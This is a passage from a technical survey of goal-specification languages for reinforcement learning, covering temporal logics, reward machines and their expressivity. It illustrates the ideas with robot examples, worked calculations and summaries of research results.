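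*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the trouble comes from chance. A robot must reach a goal without bumping into anything. On the first route, it always bumps once and then reaches the goal. On the second, it reaches the goal without a bump with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it gets stuck against an obstacle forever. Under the formula ¬bump U goal, the first route scores 0 and the second scores 1 − p, so the second ranks higher whenever p is below 1.

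Now suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for every step in contact with an obstacle, with a discount factor of 0.8. The total penalty for being stuck forever is then 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the penalty for one bump. If p is 0.1, the second route's average penalty is half that of one bump, and any r above 0.16 makes it the better route. If p is 0.3, its average penalty is one and a half times that of one bump, so no value of r can make it better, and raising r only makes it worse.

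A designer who knows the building could still write a suitable reward for it, as with the fire door in the previous section, but the formula works unchanged in every building. Littman and colleagues compare a reward function to a program, the environment to its input and the policy to its output. They want one program that works for all inputs.

However, a run either satisfies an LTL formula or does not, so LTL cannot rank the kitchen robot's three policies as a Markov reward did. Each language can therefore express something the other cannot. LTL also ignores degree, so reaching the charger after a year counts as much as reaching it after a minute, and dipping one wheel in a puddle is as bad as driving into a lake.

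A formula also depends on its propositions being grounded. If the robot's image classifier labels deep water as a glossy floor, *water* will be false even when the robot is in deep water. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) gives formal conditions under which propositions tied to a robot's sensors are enough to express a given task.

### The price of "always"

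A goal is much harder to learn when it must hold forever. Suppose a robot has a fixed probability p of failing at each step, and the goal is G safe ("always be safe"). The probability of being safe for t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ. This stays at 1 if p is 0, but if p is one in a million it shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so the probability of being safe forever is 0.

The robot has to run for roughly a million steps to tell these two cases apart. Even then, if p is one in a million, there is a 37% chance that it has seen no failure. A robot choosing between a perfectly safe machine and one with this flaw could test each for a thousand steps, see no failures and have to guess. If it guesses wrong, it scores 0 instead of 1.

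With a discounted reward, this jump disappears. If the robot earns 1 for every safe step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total is 100 when p is 0 and about 99.99 when p is one in a million. A wrong guess about p barely changes the total because discounting gives very little weight to the distant future, when the failure would probably occur.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, work out which formulas have this problem. They use a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ above 0, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it needs can grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, since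 nobody knows them in advance.

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. For example, safe ∧ X safe is settled after two steps. No finite number of steps can show that F charger is false, since the robot may still reach the charger, or that G ¬water is true, since it may still get wet. The robot's task combines the two and isn't learnable either.

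Their proof uses an example that works like a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has probability p of opening a door to the charger, and each press of the other has probability p of opening a trapdoor with no way back. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is F charger, so always pressing the button that opens the door succeeds with probability 1. A second room is the same except that the buttons are swapped. Any policy's success probabilities in the two rooms add up to 1, so no policy can be close to the best in both.

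Until something opens, the robot has no evidence about which room it is in. In at least one of the rooms, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of settling on a bad policy if nothing has opened. The chance that nothing opens in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ, so keeping the risk of a bad policy below δ requires:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

If p is one in a million and δ is 0.1, the robot needs at least 1.6 million presses. A smaller p requires more, so no fixed number is enough for every room. Yang and colleagues then show that for every formula that isn't finitary, they can label the states of such a pair of environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching the charger.

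They also tested several published algorithms. In the main experiment, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-best policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment. A robot can still learn well where failures are common enough to notice, and engineers can get a guarantee if they know a lower bound on the probabilities. If p is at least one in a thousand, the bound in the example falls to about 1,600 presses. The difficulty seems to come from the goal more than the notation. Any language that can state "always safe" exactly will have the same problem, and a discounted reward avoids it by expressing a different goal.

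### Turning formulas into rewards

Most researchers who train agents on formulas first translate the formulas into rewards so that they can use ordinary reinforcement learning. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ask when such a translation is correct. The translator knows the states, the actions, the propositions and the formula, but not the transition probabilities. For the translation to be correct, every policy that is best under the reward must also be best under the formula, whatever those probabilities are.

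Discounted rewards fail this test even for F charger. Suppose a fast route reaches the charger immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise strands the robot. A slow route has a 0.001 chance of arriving at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The slow route is better under the formula because it is more likely to satisfy it. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the fast route has an expected return of 0.9 and the slow route only about 0.09.

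If the discount factor is raised to 0.9999, the slow route earns about 0.91, narrowly more than the alternative. But if its chance of arriving drops to one in 100,000 per step, it again earns only about 0.09. Alur and colleagues prove that every discounted reward favors the wrong policy for some transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the robot's entire history. Some existing methods do preserve the best policy when the discount factor is high enough, but the required value depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

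An average reward works better. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step after it first reaches the charger, and its score is the average per step over an unlimited run. That average is 1 if the robot reaches the charger, however late, and 0 if it never does, so a policy's score equals its probability of success. This takes one bit of memory, which a reward machine can supply. A similar reward works for "always safe".

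Choosing a reward is harder for G F charger, which means returning to the charger again and again. A robot that is certain to return once every thousand steps satisfies the formula with probability 1. Another robot has a 90% chance of sitting at the charger forever and a 10% chance of never reaching it, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. If each step at the charger earns 1, the first robot's expected average reward per step is 0.001 and the second's is 0.9, so the reward favors the robot that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that depends only on the propositions can favor the policies most likely to satisfy this formula in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for the states of a particular environment could do so.

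*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL formula can be translated correctly into average rewards if the rewards can use finite memory, but in general not if they are Markov. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges to the best policy in the limit. This is compatible with the result of Yang and colleagues, because convergence in the limit doesn't bound how long it takes to reach a good policy.

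In 2025, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* took a more direct approach to a smaller class of goals, without discounting or dividing the learning into episodes. These are goals that no finite sequence of early steps can spoil, such as returning to the charger repeatedly. The paper argues that many practical goals belong to this class. Safety rules, such as a ban on touching water, generally don't, because one violation at the start breaks them for good.

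### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues had proposed changing the logic instead. In their geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step, so "always safe" means "safe until the operator expires". If that chance is 1%, the operator lasts about 100 steps on average. The probability of satisfying "always safe" is then 1 when p is 0 and about 0.9999 when p is one in a million. These are the earlier discounted totals divided by 100, since a 1% chance of expiring at each step has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.

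GLTL can still express order. In one example, a robot on a grid had to reach a red square without touching blue and then go to a green square. The best policy took it round a barrier of blue squares to reach red and then straight through the barrier to green, because the ban on blue applied only until the robot reached red. Keeping track of the formula's progress increased the number of states from 25 to 98.

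The drawback is that "eventually" and "always" lose their usual meanings. If the operators have a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the slow route to the charger scores about 0.09 and the fast one 0.9, just as under the discounted reward. A robot that is certain to drive into water at step 10,000 still gets a nearly perfect score for always avoiding it.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) argues that GLTL has no clear meaning when operators are nested. It studies a different variant, discounted LTL, which gives each run a score between 0 and 1. With a discount factor λ, "eventually a" scores λⁿ if a first becomes true after n steps, and "always a" scores 1 − λⁿ if a first becomes false after n steps. "a and b" scores the lower of the scores for a and b. Unlike ordinary LTL, discounted LTL can rank a faster run above a slower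 one, and it is PAC-learnable.

But a run that violates part of a goal can score as high as one that satisfies all of it. Suppose λ is 0.99 and the robot reaches the charger after 10 steps, which scores about 0.904. If it never touches water, the avoidance part scores 1, and the total, which is the lower of the two scores, is about 0.904. If it drives into water after 500 steps, the avoidance part scores about 0.993, so the total is unchanged. No run can satisfy the contradiction "always dry and eventually not dry", but a robot that stays dry for 69 steps and then gets wet scores about 0.5 on it.

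The best policy may need unlimited memory if different operators have different discount factors, but finite memory is enough if they all share one.

A simpler option is to set a time limit, such as "no water for the next 10,000 steps". That formula is finitary, so the guarantee applies again, and its meaning is exact. But someone has to choose the number, and in plain LTL the formula needs 10,000 terms. Signal temporal logic (STL) avoids the long formula by attaching time intervals to the operators. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) explains that STL formulas describe real-valued signals. For example, G[0,30] (distance ≥ 1) could mean that the robot stays at least 1 metre from water for 30 seconds. STL can also measure how well a run satisfies a formula. A robot whose closest distance to water was 1.4 metres would satisfy this one with a margin of 0.4.

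### Can people understand the formulas?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic because, they say, people can understand it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this and found that none had tested the claim on people. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults from MIT's pool of volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems.

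Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case showed a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win for blue, no plan could meet it, or some plan could meet it and still lose. They saw the specification as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and they earned money for correct answers.

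On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they usually misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Greater familiarity with formal methods went with somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 participants who knew formal methods well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

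Participants preferred the English version, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. The hard part seems to be working out everything a rule permits, which would be just as hard in ordinary prose. This is consistent with an earlier study, in which students learning the specification language Z identified symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%.

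Everyone in the study was new to the task, so the 45% doesn't show how often engineers misjudge formulas at work, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply it to real robots. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew some LTL, and they were more accurate on the narrower question of whether one given run satisfied a formula. They were also fairly good at translating formulas into English, but translating English into formulas exposed many misconceptions, including about "eventually" and "until".

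### From English to logic

Language models could write the formulas instead, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on existing benchmarks, which test only the logic. They check, for example, whether "eventually reach the charger" becomes F a, but not whether the system links a to the charger in its environment. English and Walker built a benchmark with three environments and thousands of specifications to test both. The systems still translated the logic accurately but had trouble connecting the propositions to the environment, which is the grounding problem again.

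*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that language models are less often correct when translating English into temporal logic if the formula is larger or has more nested temporal operators. The length of the English sentence is a less consistent predictor of success, so even a short request can be hard to translate.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gave 15 English requirements to six language models. About 75% of single attempts were correct, but the rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the requirement. With five attempts each, all six models produced at least one correct formula for 12 of the requirements. Only two models ever got the hardest requirement right. Fifteen requirements is a small sample, and extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the correct formula.

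Automatic checks can't reliably establish that a formula has the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that restricts a model's output to the grammar of linear temporal logic (LTL) and repairs errors. About 86% of its formulas were well-formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so most of the formulas that passed every check were still wrong. The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse, with at most 15.4%, but they date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

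A person therefore has to compare the formula with what they wanted, and the capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people approve too readily. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs alongside a specification, or asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, but they haven't tested either idea. For the robot, the most useful example would be a run in which it charges and then drives into a puddle, because F charger ∧ G ¬water forbids that run and ¬water U charger allows it.

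## Rewards that remember the stage of a task

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. Reaching the office should earn a reward only if the robot already has the coffee. A temporal logic formula can state that order, but a run can only satisfy or violate it. A reward machine tracks the order and can also give different rewards for different results. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed this language in 2018 and give a full account of it in *Reward Machines* (2020).

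### Fetching coffee

A reward machine has a finite set of states, which correspond to stages of the task, and transitions between them. Each transition has a condition and a reward. The conditions refer to events, such as "the robot is at the office". A separate program, called the labelling function, detects which events have occurred at each step. The machine then follows the transition whose condition is true and outputs that transition's reward.

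In the office example, the building also contains decorations, which the robot breaks if it steps on them. Three stages are enough:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | decoration | finished | 0 |
| has coffee | office, no decoration | finished | 1 |
| has coffee | decoration | finished | 0 |

Anything else leaves the stage unchanged and pays 0.

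Suppose the building is just a coffee stand, a corridor and an office in a row. The robot starts in the corridor and goes the wrong way first:

| Step | Robot moves to | Event | Stage afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | office | no coffee | 0 |
| 2 | corridor | none | no coffee | 0 |
| 3 | coffee stand | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | corridor | none | has coffee | 0 |
| 5 | office | office | finished | 1 |

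Steps 1 and 5 are the same move, from the corridor to the office, but the robot receives a reward only for step 5. A Markov reward that depends only on the robot's location would give both steps the same reward.

### Pairing the stage with the location

The solution is a compact way of adding memory to the state. The learning algorithm treats each pair of a location s and a stage u as a single state. The reward then depends only on the latest pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markov again, and the usual equation applies:

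V(s, u) = the maximum, over actions a, of the average of r + γ V(s′, u′)

With γ = 0.9, being in the corridor with coffee has a value of 1, because the next step earns a reward of 1. Being at the stand with coffee has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and being in the corridor without coffee has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best move from the corridor is towards the office with coffee and towards the stand without it. A deterministic policy that depends only on the location would always move in the same direction from the corridor, so it would never deliver the coffee.

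Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy earns the same expected return in the paired environment as under the original machine. Any algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy for a Markov reward will therefore find the best policy in the paired environment too. Pairing increases the number of states only modestly. For example, a grid of 108 squares with two unfinished stages has 216 pairs.

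An algorithm with access to the machine can also learn faster. If the robot wanders into the office without coffee, an ordinary algorithm learns only that the move earned nothing. An algorithm with the machine can also calculate what the same move would have earned with coffee, and learn from that imagined experience as well as the real one. The robot then starts learning the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

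Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. The robot averaged 9 laps per 1,000 steps by the end of training with the imagined experiences, while the same basic algorithm without them was no better than random after 30 million steps. The method helped much less when the robot had to run past a series of points in one direction, probably because it had little chance to practise later stages by accident.

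They also tried training a separate policy for each transition between stages. This method often learned faster at first but could settle on a worse route, because a policy trained only to get coffee goes to the nearest stand, even if another stand would make the whole trip shorter.

### What a reward machine can express

A machine with one stage can express any Markov reward. Additional stages let it express tasks with sequences, loops and choices, such as patrolling four places in order or collecting coffee and mail in either order.

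However, a reward machine has a finite number of stages. Suppose a robot may pick up any number of parcels and should earn a reward whenever it has delivered them all. The machine would need a different stage for each number of undelivered parcels, and that number has no limit. If the robot can carry only five parcels, six stages are enough. Formally, a reward machine can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns that a device with finite memory can recognise. Later researchers have added counters to get around this limit.

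A time limit also removes the problem in principle. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that if runs have a maximum length, a reward machine can express any history-dependent reward with finitely many values. But the proof gives the machine separate states for the steps of every possible run, which causes the growth in memory that reward machines are supposed to avoid.

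Reward machines with discounting also can't reproduce goals whose value jumps, such as "never touch water". As with "always safe" in the previous section, the probability of staying dry forever drops from 1 to 0 if the robot has any fixed chance ε above 0 of touching water at each step. The formula therefore ranks ε = 0 first and all other values equal last. A discounted return changes only slightly when ε changes slightly, so if every ε above 0 has the same return, ε = 0 must have it too, and the ranking is lost. A reward machine can express this goal if the score is the average reward per step, by giving a reward of 1 per step until the robot first touches water and 0 from then on. Without memory of whether the robot has touched water, the average would depend only on how often it does so, and would therefore change gradually with ε and fail in the same way. Subramani and colleagues prove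 that reward machines, LTL and average rewards without memory can each express a task that the other two cannot.

### Learning the machine by asking questions

When an agent receives rewards for a task in stages but hasn't been given the machine, it can try to infer the machine from the events and rewards in its own runs. Xu and colleagues do this by adapting L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state device by asking a teacher questions. Their agent has no teacher, so it has to find the answers by acting.

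One kind of question, a membership query, is whether a particular sequence of events and rewards can occur. In the office, for example, the agent might ask whether "coffee, reward 0" can come before "office, reward 1". It tries to make these events happen in that order, and the algorithm gives it a temporary reward for each one. If the environment gives a different reward along the way, the answer is no. If the agent hasn't produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the algorithm records a provisional no and corrects it if the sequence occurs later.

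The algorithm uses the answers to its queries to decide which histories belong to the same stage. Going to the office gives a reward of 0 both at the start and after an earlier visit without coffee, so these two histories can share a stage. After the robot has picked up coffee, going to the office gives a reward of 1, so that history needs another stage. The algorithm keeps making queries until every history fits a stage and histories in the same stage still match after each further event.

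The other kind of question is an equivalence query, which checks whether the resulting machine is correct. The agent trains with the machine and compares the rewards it predicts with the ones the environment gives. If the machine predicts that the agent will never receive a reward, but the agent receives 1 for taking coffee to the office, that run is a counterexample. The algorithm adds the run and its prefixes to its records, makes new membership queries and builds a new machine.

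With a reliable teacher, L* needs at most n − 1 equivalence queries to learn a device with n states. Without such a teacher, the agent never gets confirmation that its machine is correct, so in practice it keeps looking for counterexamples until the training time runs out. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent almost surely finds a machine that gives the right rewards for every sequence of events that can actually occur. But the proof assumes episodes of at least 2^(m+1) × (k + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of states in the environment and k is the number in the machine. For their office grid of 108 squares, that is more than 10³³ steps. Their experiments used episodes of 200 to 800 steps, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

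The method still worked well in those experiments. Xu and colleagues compared it with two other methods that infer reward machines and with a standard algorithm that received a record of past states. The table gives the approximate number of training steps before each method reached an optimal policy, averaged over 10 runs:

| Task | Training limit | Xu and colleagues | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
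| Office: four stops in order | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | not reached |
| Office: three stops, then repeat | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | not reached |
| Office: six stops in order | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Minecraft-like grid: make a hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached |
| Minecraft-like grid: make a spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached |

The paper claims that its method was at least 88.8% faster than the other methods, but 4.0 million steps is only about 11% fewer than 4.5 million. The others might also have succeeded with more training.

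In these experiments, a program gave the rewards, so the agent was recovering a rule that somebody had already written. Learning a rule that exists only in a person's head would take much more human effort, because the person would have to watch and score every episode. The spear task took about 425 episodes of 400 steps, and the six-stop office task took about 5,000 episodes of 800 steps.

### Groups of objects

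Ordinary reward machines have a separate event for each object. If a robot has to visit every yellow checkpoint before going to a goal, the stages must record which ones it has visited. Two checkpoints give four combinations, and six give 64. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, January 2025) lets conditions use "all" and "any", so a single transition can require the robot to have visited all the yellow checkpoints.

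They tested this on a grid of coloured checkpoints, two of them yellow. When the task was to visit both yellow checkpoints and then the goal, their method found the right machine in the third round of training, and an older method found its equivalent in the fourth. A harder task required visiting any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones, then checkpoint 7 and finally the goal. Their method learned this task, but the older one, which needed a machine with two more states and twice as many transitions, ran out of time. Reusing the machine and policies from the two-checkpoint task made training faster on grids with four and six yellow checkpoints.

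But the robot still has to remember which yellow checkpoints it has visited, so Ardon and colleagues add a yes-or-no entry for each one to the robot's state. With six checkpoints, those entries still have 64 combinations. The machine is smaller and easier to learn, but much of the memory has moved into the robot's state.

### Noisy rewards

The methods so far also assume that the same events always earn the same rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task in which a robot finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. Two runs with the same events might earn rewards of 0.95 and 1. An ordinary learner would either find no machine that fits both runs or keep adding states to explain the noise.

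In an October 2025 paper that extends a shorter 2022 version, Corazza and colleagues let each transition give a random reward drawn from a fixed distribution. Their learner accepts a machine if every observed reward is within a known distance of the machine's predicted average. It starts with one-state machines and adds one state at a time until it finds a machine that fits all the counterexamples, so the result is as small as possible.

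The new method learned the best policy in both the mining task and a crop-farming task, while an older method timed out in both. Each method was tested 10 times per task. A simpler method replayed each surprising run and averaged the rewards. In the mining task, it used 20 replays per run and was slower than the new method. In the farming task, it needed only 5 replays per run but got stuck, because the same run rarely happened twice. Without noise, all three methods did about equally well.

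The method requires a known bound on the noise, and the noise must be small enough not to hide real differences between rewards. If one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives one between 0 and 1, their averages are 0.15 and 0.5, but with a noise bound of 0.5 the learner can't tell them apart. Sensors come with a stated margin of error, as Corazza and colleagues point out, but there is usually no such figure for people who score a robot's behaviour.

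### Where the events come from

All these machines depend on a labelling function, so someone has to decide that "coffee" and "office" matter and write a program that recognises them. Corazza and colleagues describe the labels as knowledge the user provides. They note that the function can return the raw step when the user has no labels, and they do this on the farm. That is practical there because the field has only three conditions (good, medium and bad) and the robot has only a few actions. In a larger environment, the learner would have to sort through far more events.

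*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, March 2026) removes the labelling function. Each transition in a symbolic reward machine has a condition on the environment's raw state, such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6", where x is one of the robot's coordinates. The user can supply a list of possible conditions, or just a template such as "x is between b₁ and b₂" for which the learner fills in the numbers. With first-order machines, someone would have to define each interval in advance.

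Krug and Neider tested this in an office where the robot had to visit two rooms in order and return to the start, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. They also tested it on a second office task and on a car that had to climb one hill, stop in the valley and climb the opposite hill. In the office with discrete squares, the method learned optimal policies with either a list of conditions or a template. In the continuous environments, the policies were good but not optimal. With the template, the method learned the boundaries of the first room in the continuous office, which was one unit wide, to within about 0.002 units.

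Krug and Neider say that the template version needs no information beyond the states and rewards that any environment provides. This seems too strong, since the user still chooses the template, and their convergence proof assumes that the template can express the right conditions. Their template describes a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each part of the state. This suits a room, which is a rectangle in the robot's coordinates. If the robot had only camera images, a box would set limits on each pixel's brightness, and no such box would contain every picture of a cup of coffee and no other pictures.

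## Seventeen ways of stating a goal compared

Subramani and colleagues compare the expressivity of 17 specification languages. For every ordered pair, they ask whether one language can state every policy ordering that the other can, in every environment. This makes 17 × 17 = 289 questions, counting each language's comparison with itself, and they answer all of them by proof. Temporal logic and discounted reward machines, for example, can each state something the other cannot. Temporal logic can state "never touch water" exactly, and a reward machine can rank three behaviours that are each certain. Some languages are equally expressive, so the 17 form only 11 groups.

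### Success with probability at least 0.5

Markov rewards, reward machines, average rewards and LTL all handle chance by giving each run a score and scoring a policy by the average over the runs it can produce. In LTL, for example, a run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The most general language of this kind lets people give any run any score, but it still can't express some simple goals.

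Suppose a robot chooses at random between two doors, one leading to its charger and the other to a dead end. Its owner wants it to reach the charger with probability at least 0.5 and doesn't care beyond that. Let g be the score of a run that reaches the charger and b the score of a run that doesn't. If the robot succeeds with probability p, its average score is:

p g + (1 − p) b = b + p (g − b)

The owner considers 0.6 and 0.9 equally good, so the scores must satisfy:

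b + 0.6 (g − b) = b + 0.9 (g − b)

This requires 0.3 (g − b) = 0, so g = b. But then a robot that succeeds with probability 0.1 also scores b, although the owner considers it worse. The average is linear in p, so if it is constant between 0.6 and 0.9, it is constant everywhere.

The owner can state the goal by applying a function to the average return. With a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, the average return is p, and the function turns any average of at least 0.5 into 1 and any lower average into 0. Subramani and colleagues call this language outer nonlinear Markov rewards. A shorter name is "thresholded rewards", after the simplest case, although the function can be anything. The absolute value, for example, solves the corridor problem without memory. If keeping left earns 1 and keeping right earns −1, the two consistent policies average 10 and −10, which both become 10, while the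 two inconsistent ones average 0.

An owner who only wants a good policy doesn't need the threshold, because a robot that maximises its chance of success will reach 0.5 if any robot can. The threshold matters when the owner also wants something else, such as a low electricity bill. A robot that maximises its chance of success would then use electricity to raise that chance from 0.6 to 0.9, which is worth nothing to the owner.

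The goal also breaks the independence axiom. Success probabilities of 0.6 and 1 are equally good, but if a coin flip decides whether the robot sets out at all, they become 0.3 and 0.5, and only 0.5 meets the goal. Goals that can't be stated as an average of run scores typically break either independence or continuity, so Subramani and colleagues wonder whether more expressive languages would add much. Breaking independence does seem reasonable when the goal is a fixed pass mark, such as a legal minimum.

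Regularised rewards also differ from averaged run scores by adding a bonus or penalty at each step that depends on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. Suppose a guard robot chooses one of two gates to watch, and its owner wants the choice to be unpredictable. With a bonus for randomness, choosing each gate half the time can score higher than always choosing the same one. This can't happen with an averaged run score, because the score of a mixture always lies between the scores of the two gates.

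### Counting how often each step happens

A thresholded reward loses information because it reduces a policy's behavior to one average before applying the function. Suppose a robot inspects one of three rooms at each step, and its goal is to inspect all three eventually. Say rooms A, B and C earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always inspects room B earns a discounted total of 10. A robot that picks a room at random each time also earns 10 on average. Only the second robot achieves the goal, but the function receives 10 in both cases, so it returns the same result for both.

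Other rewards don't help. If the three rooms give different rewards, one reward lies between the other two, and some mixture of all three rooms earns exactly as much as visiting only the room with the middle reward. If two rooms give the same reward, a robot that ignores one of them can earn as much as a robot that visits both.

Three separate rewards, one for each room, solve this. The owner averages each reward across runs, then gives the policy a score of 1 if all three averages are above zero. This is the outer version of multi-objective reinforcement learning, which averages the rewards before combining them. The inner version combines the totals within each run and then averages. The order can change the result, as it did for the nursing robot that chose a ward by coin toss.

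To find out how much the outer version can express, Subramani and colleagues use occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure lists, for each possible step from a state s by an action a to a state s′, the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that step:

m(s, a, s′) = the sum, over all times t, of γᵗ × the probability of taking that step at time t

For the kitchen robot with γ = 0.9, the entries are:

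| Behaviour | Dock to kitchen | Stay in kitchen | Kitchen to dock | Stay at dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Never leave the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A Markov reward multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds up the results. If every step that ends in the kitchen earns 1, this gives the earlier totals of 10, 5.26 and 0.

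Suppose the owner uses four rewards, each of which equals 1 for one kind of step and 0 for the rest. Their average returns are the four entries in each row, so the owner can apply any function to the whole occupancy measure. The occupancy measure also determines how often the robot chooses each action in every state it visits, and therefore the probability of every possible run. So, given enough rewards, the outer multi-objective language can express any goal that scores each policy by the probabilities of its runs.

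### Strict priority

Some goals can't be expressed as a single score. Suppose a robot chooses a safe ramp with probability p, and later chooses to clean with probability q. Its owner gives safety strict priority, so the policy with the higher p is always better, and q matters only when two policies have the same p. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

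No weighted sum works when differences in safety can be arbitrarily small. With 1,000p + q, for example, p = 0.5 with q = 1 scores 501, while p = 0.5001 with q = 0 scores 500.1, although the owner prefers the second.

Subramani and colleagues prove that no other formula works either. For p = 0.5, the scores must rise as q goes from 0 to 1, so they span a stretch of the number line. The scores for p = 0.6 span another stretch entirely above the first. Every value of p therefore needs its own stretch, and no two can overlap. Each stretch contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so every value of p would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions. A language that ranks the pairs (p, q) directly, without turning them into a score, can state the goal.

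This proof matters less in practice than the one about the two doors, which needs only three probabilities. If p and q are always multiples of 0.001, for example, the score p + q/10,000 ranks every pair correctly.

### The whole comparison

Subramani and colleagues put Markov rewards at the bottom of the diagram of their results. Reward machines, regularised rewards and thresholded rewards can each express every goal that Markov rewards can, and more. Average rewards and LTL can't express all of those goals, so they are beside Markov rewards in the diagram. Averaged run scores can express every goal that Markov rewards, average rewards, LTL or reward machines can, but not every goal that regularised or thresholded rewards can. A single score based on several averages can express every goal that any of these languages can.

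Two languages are higher still, and each can express something the other can't. A ranking of averages can express strict priority, but it treats two policies as equal if they differ only in places the robot never visits. For example, it can't distinguish two of the kitchen robot's policies that never leave the dock and differ only in what the robot would do in the kitchen. A language that scores each policy directly can prefer one of them, but it can't express strict priority. The language at the top lists a ranking of all policies.

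| Language | A goal it can state | A goal it cannot state |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | spend as much time as possible in the kitchen | keep to the same side, without added memory |
| Average reward | never risk a pit with no way out, however small the risk | take the drier of two routes to a charger, then stay there |
| LTL | never touch water | rank three behaviours that are each certain |
| Reward machine | fetch coffee, then deliver it | never touch water, with every constant risk equally bad |
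| Averaged run score | any goal that the four languages above can state | succeed with probability at least 0.5 |
| Regularised reward | guard two gates unpredictably | keep to the same side, without added memory |
| Thresholded reward | succeed with probability at least 0.5 | inspect all three rooms |
| One score from several averages | any goal that the languages above can state | strict priority |
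| Ranking of averages | strict priority | prefer one response to an emergency that never arises |

The central finding is that LTL, reward machines, average rewards, regularised rewards and thresholded rewards can each express a policy ordering that none of the other four can. Subramani and colleagues therefore advise people to know several languages and choose one for the task.

These results depend on measuring expressivity by policy orderings. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because they can't express specifications over infinite sequences. That makes sense if expressivity means which runs a specification can pick out as correct, but not if it means which policy orderings a specification can express.

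### What the proofs assume

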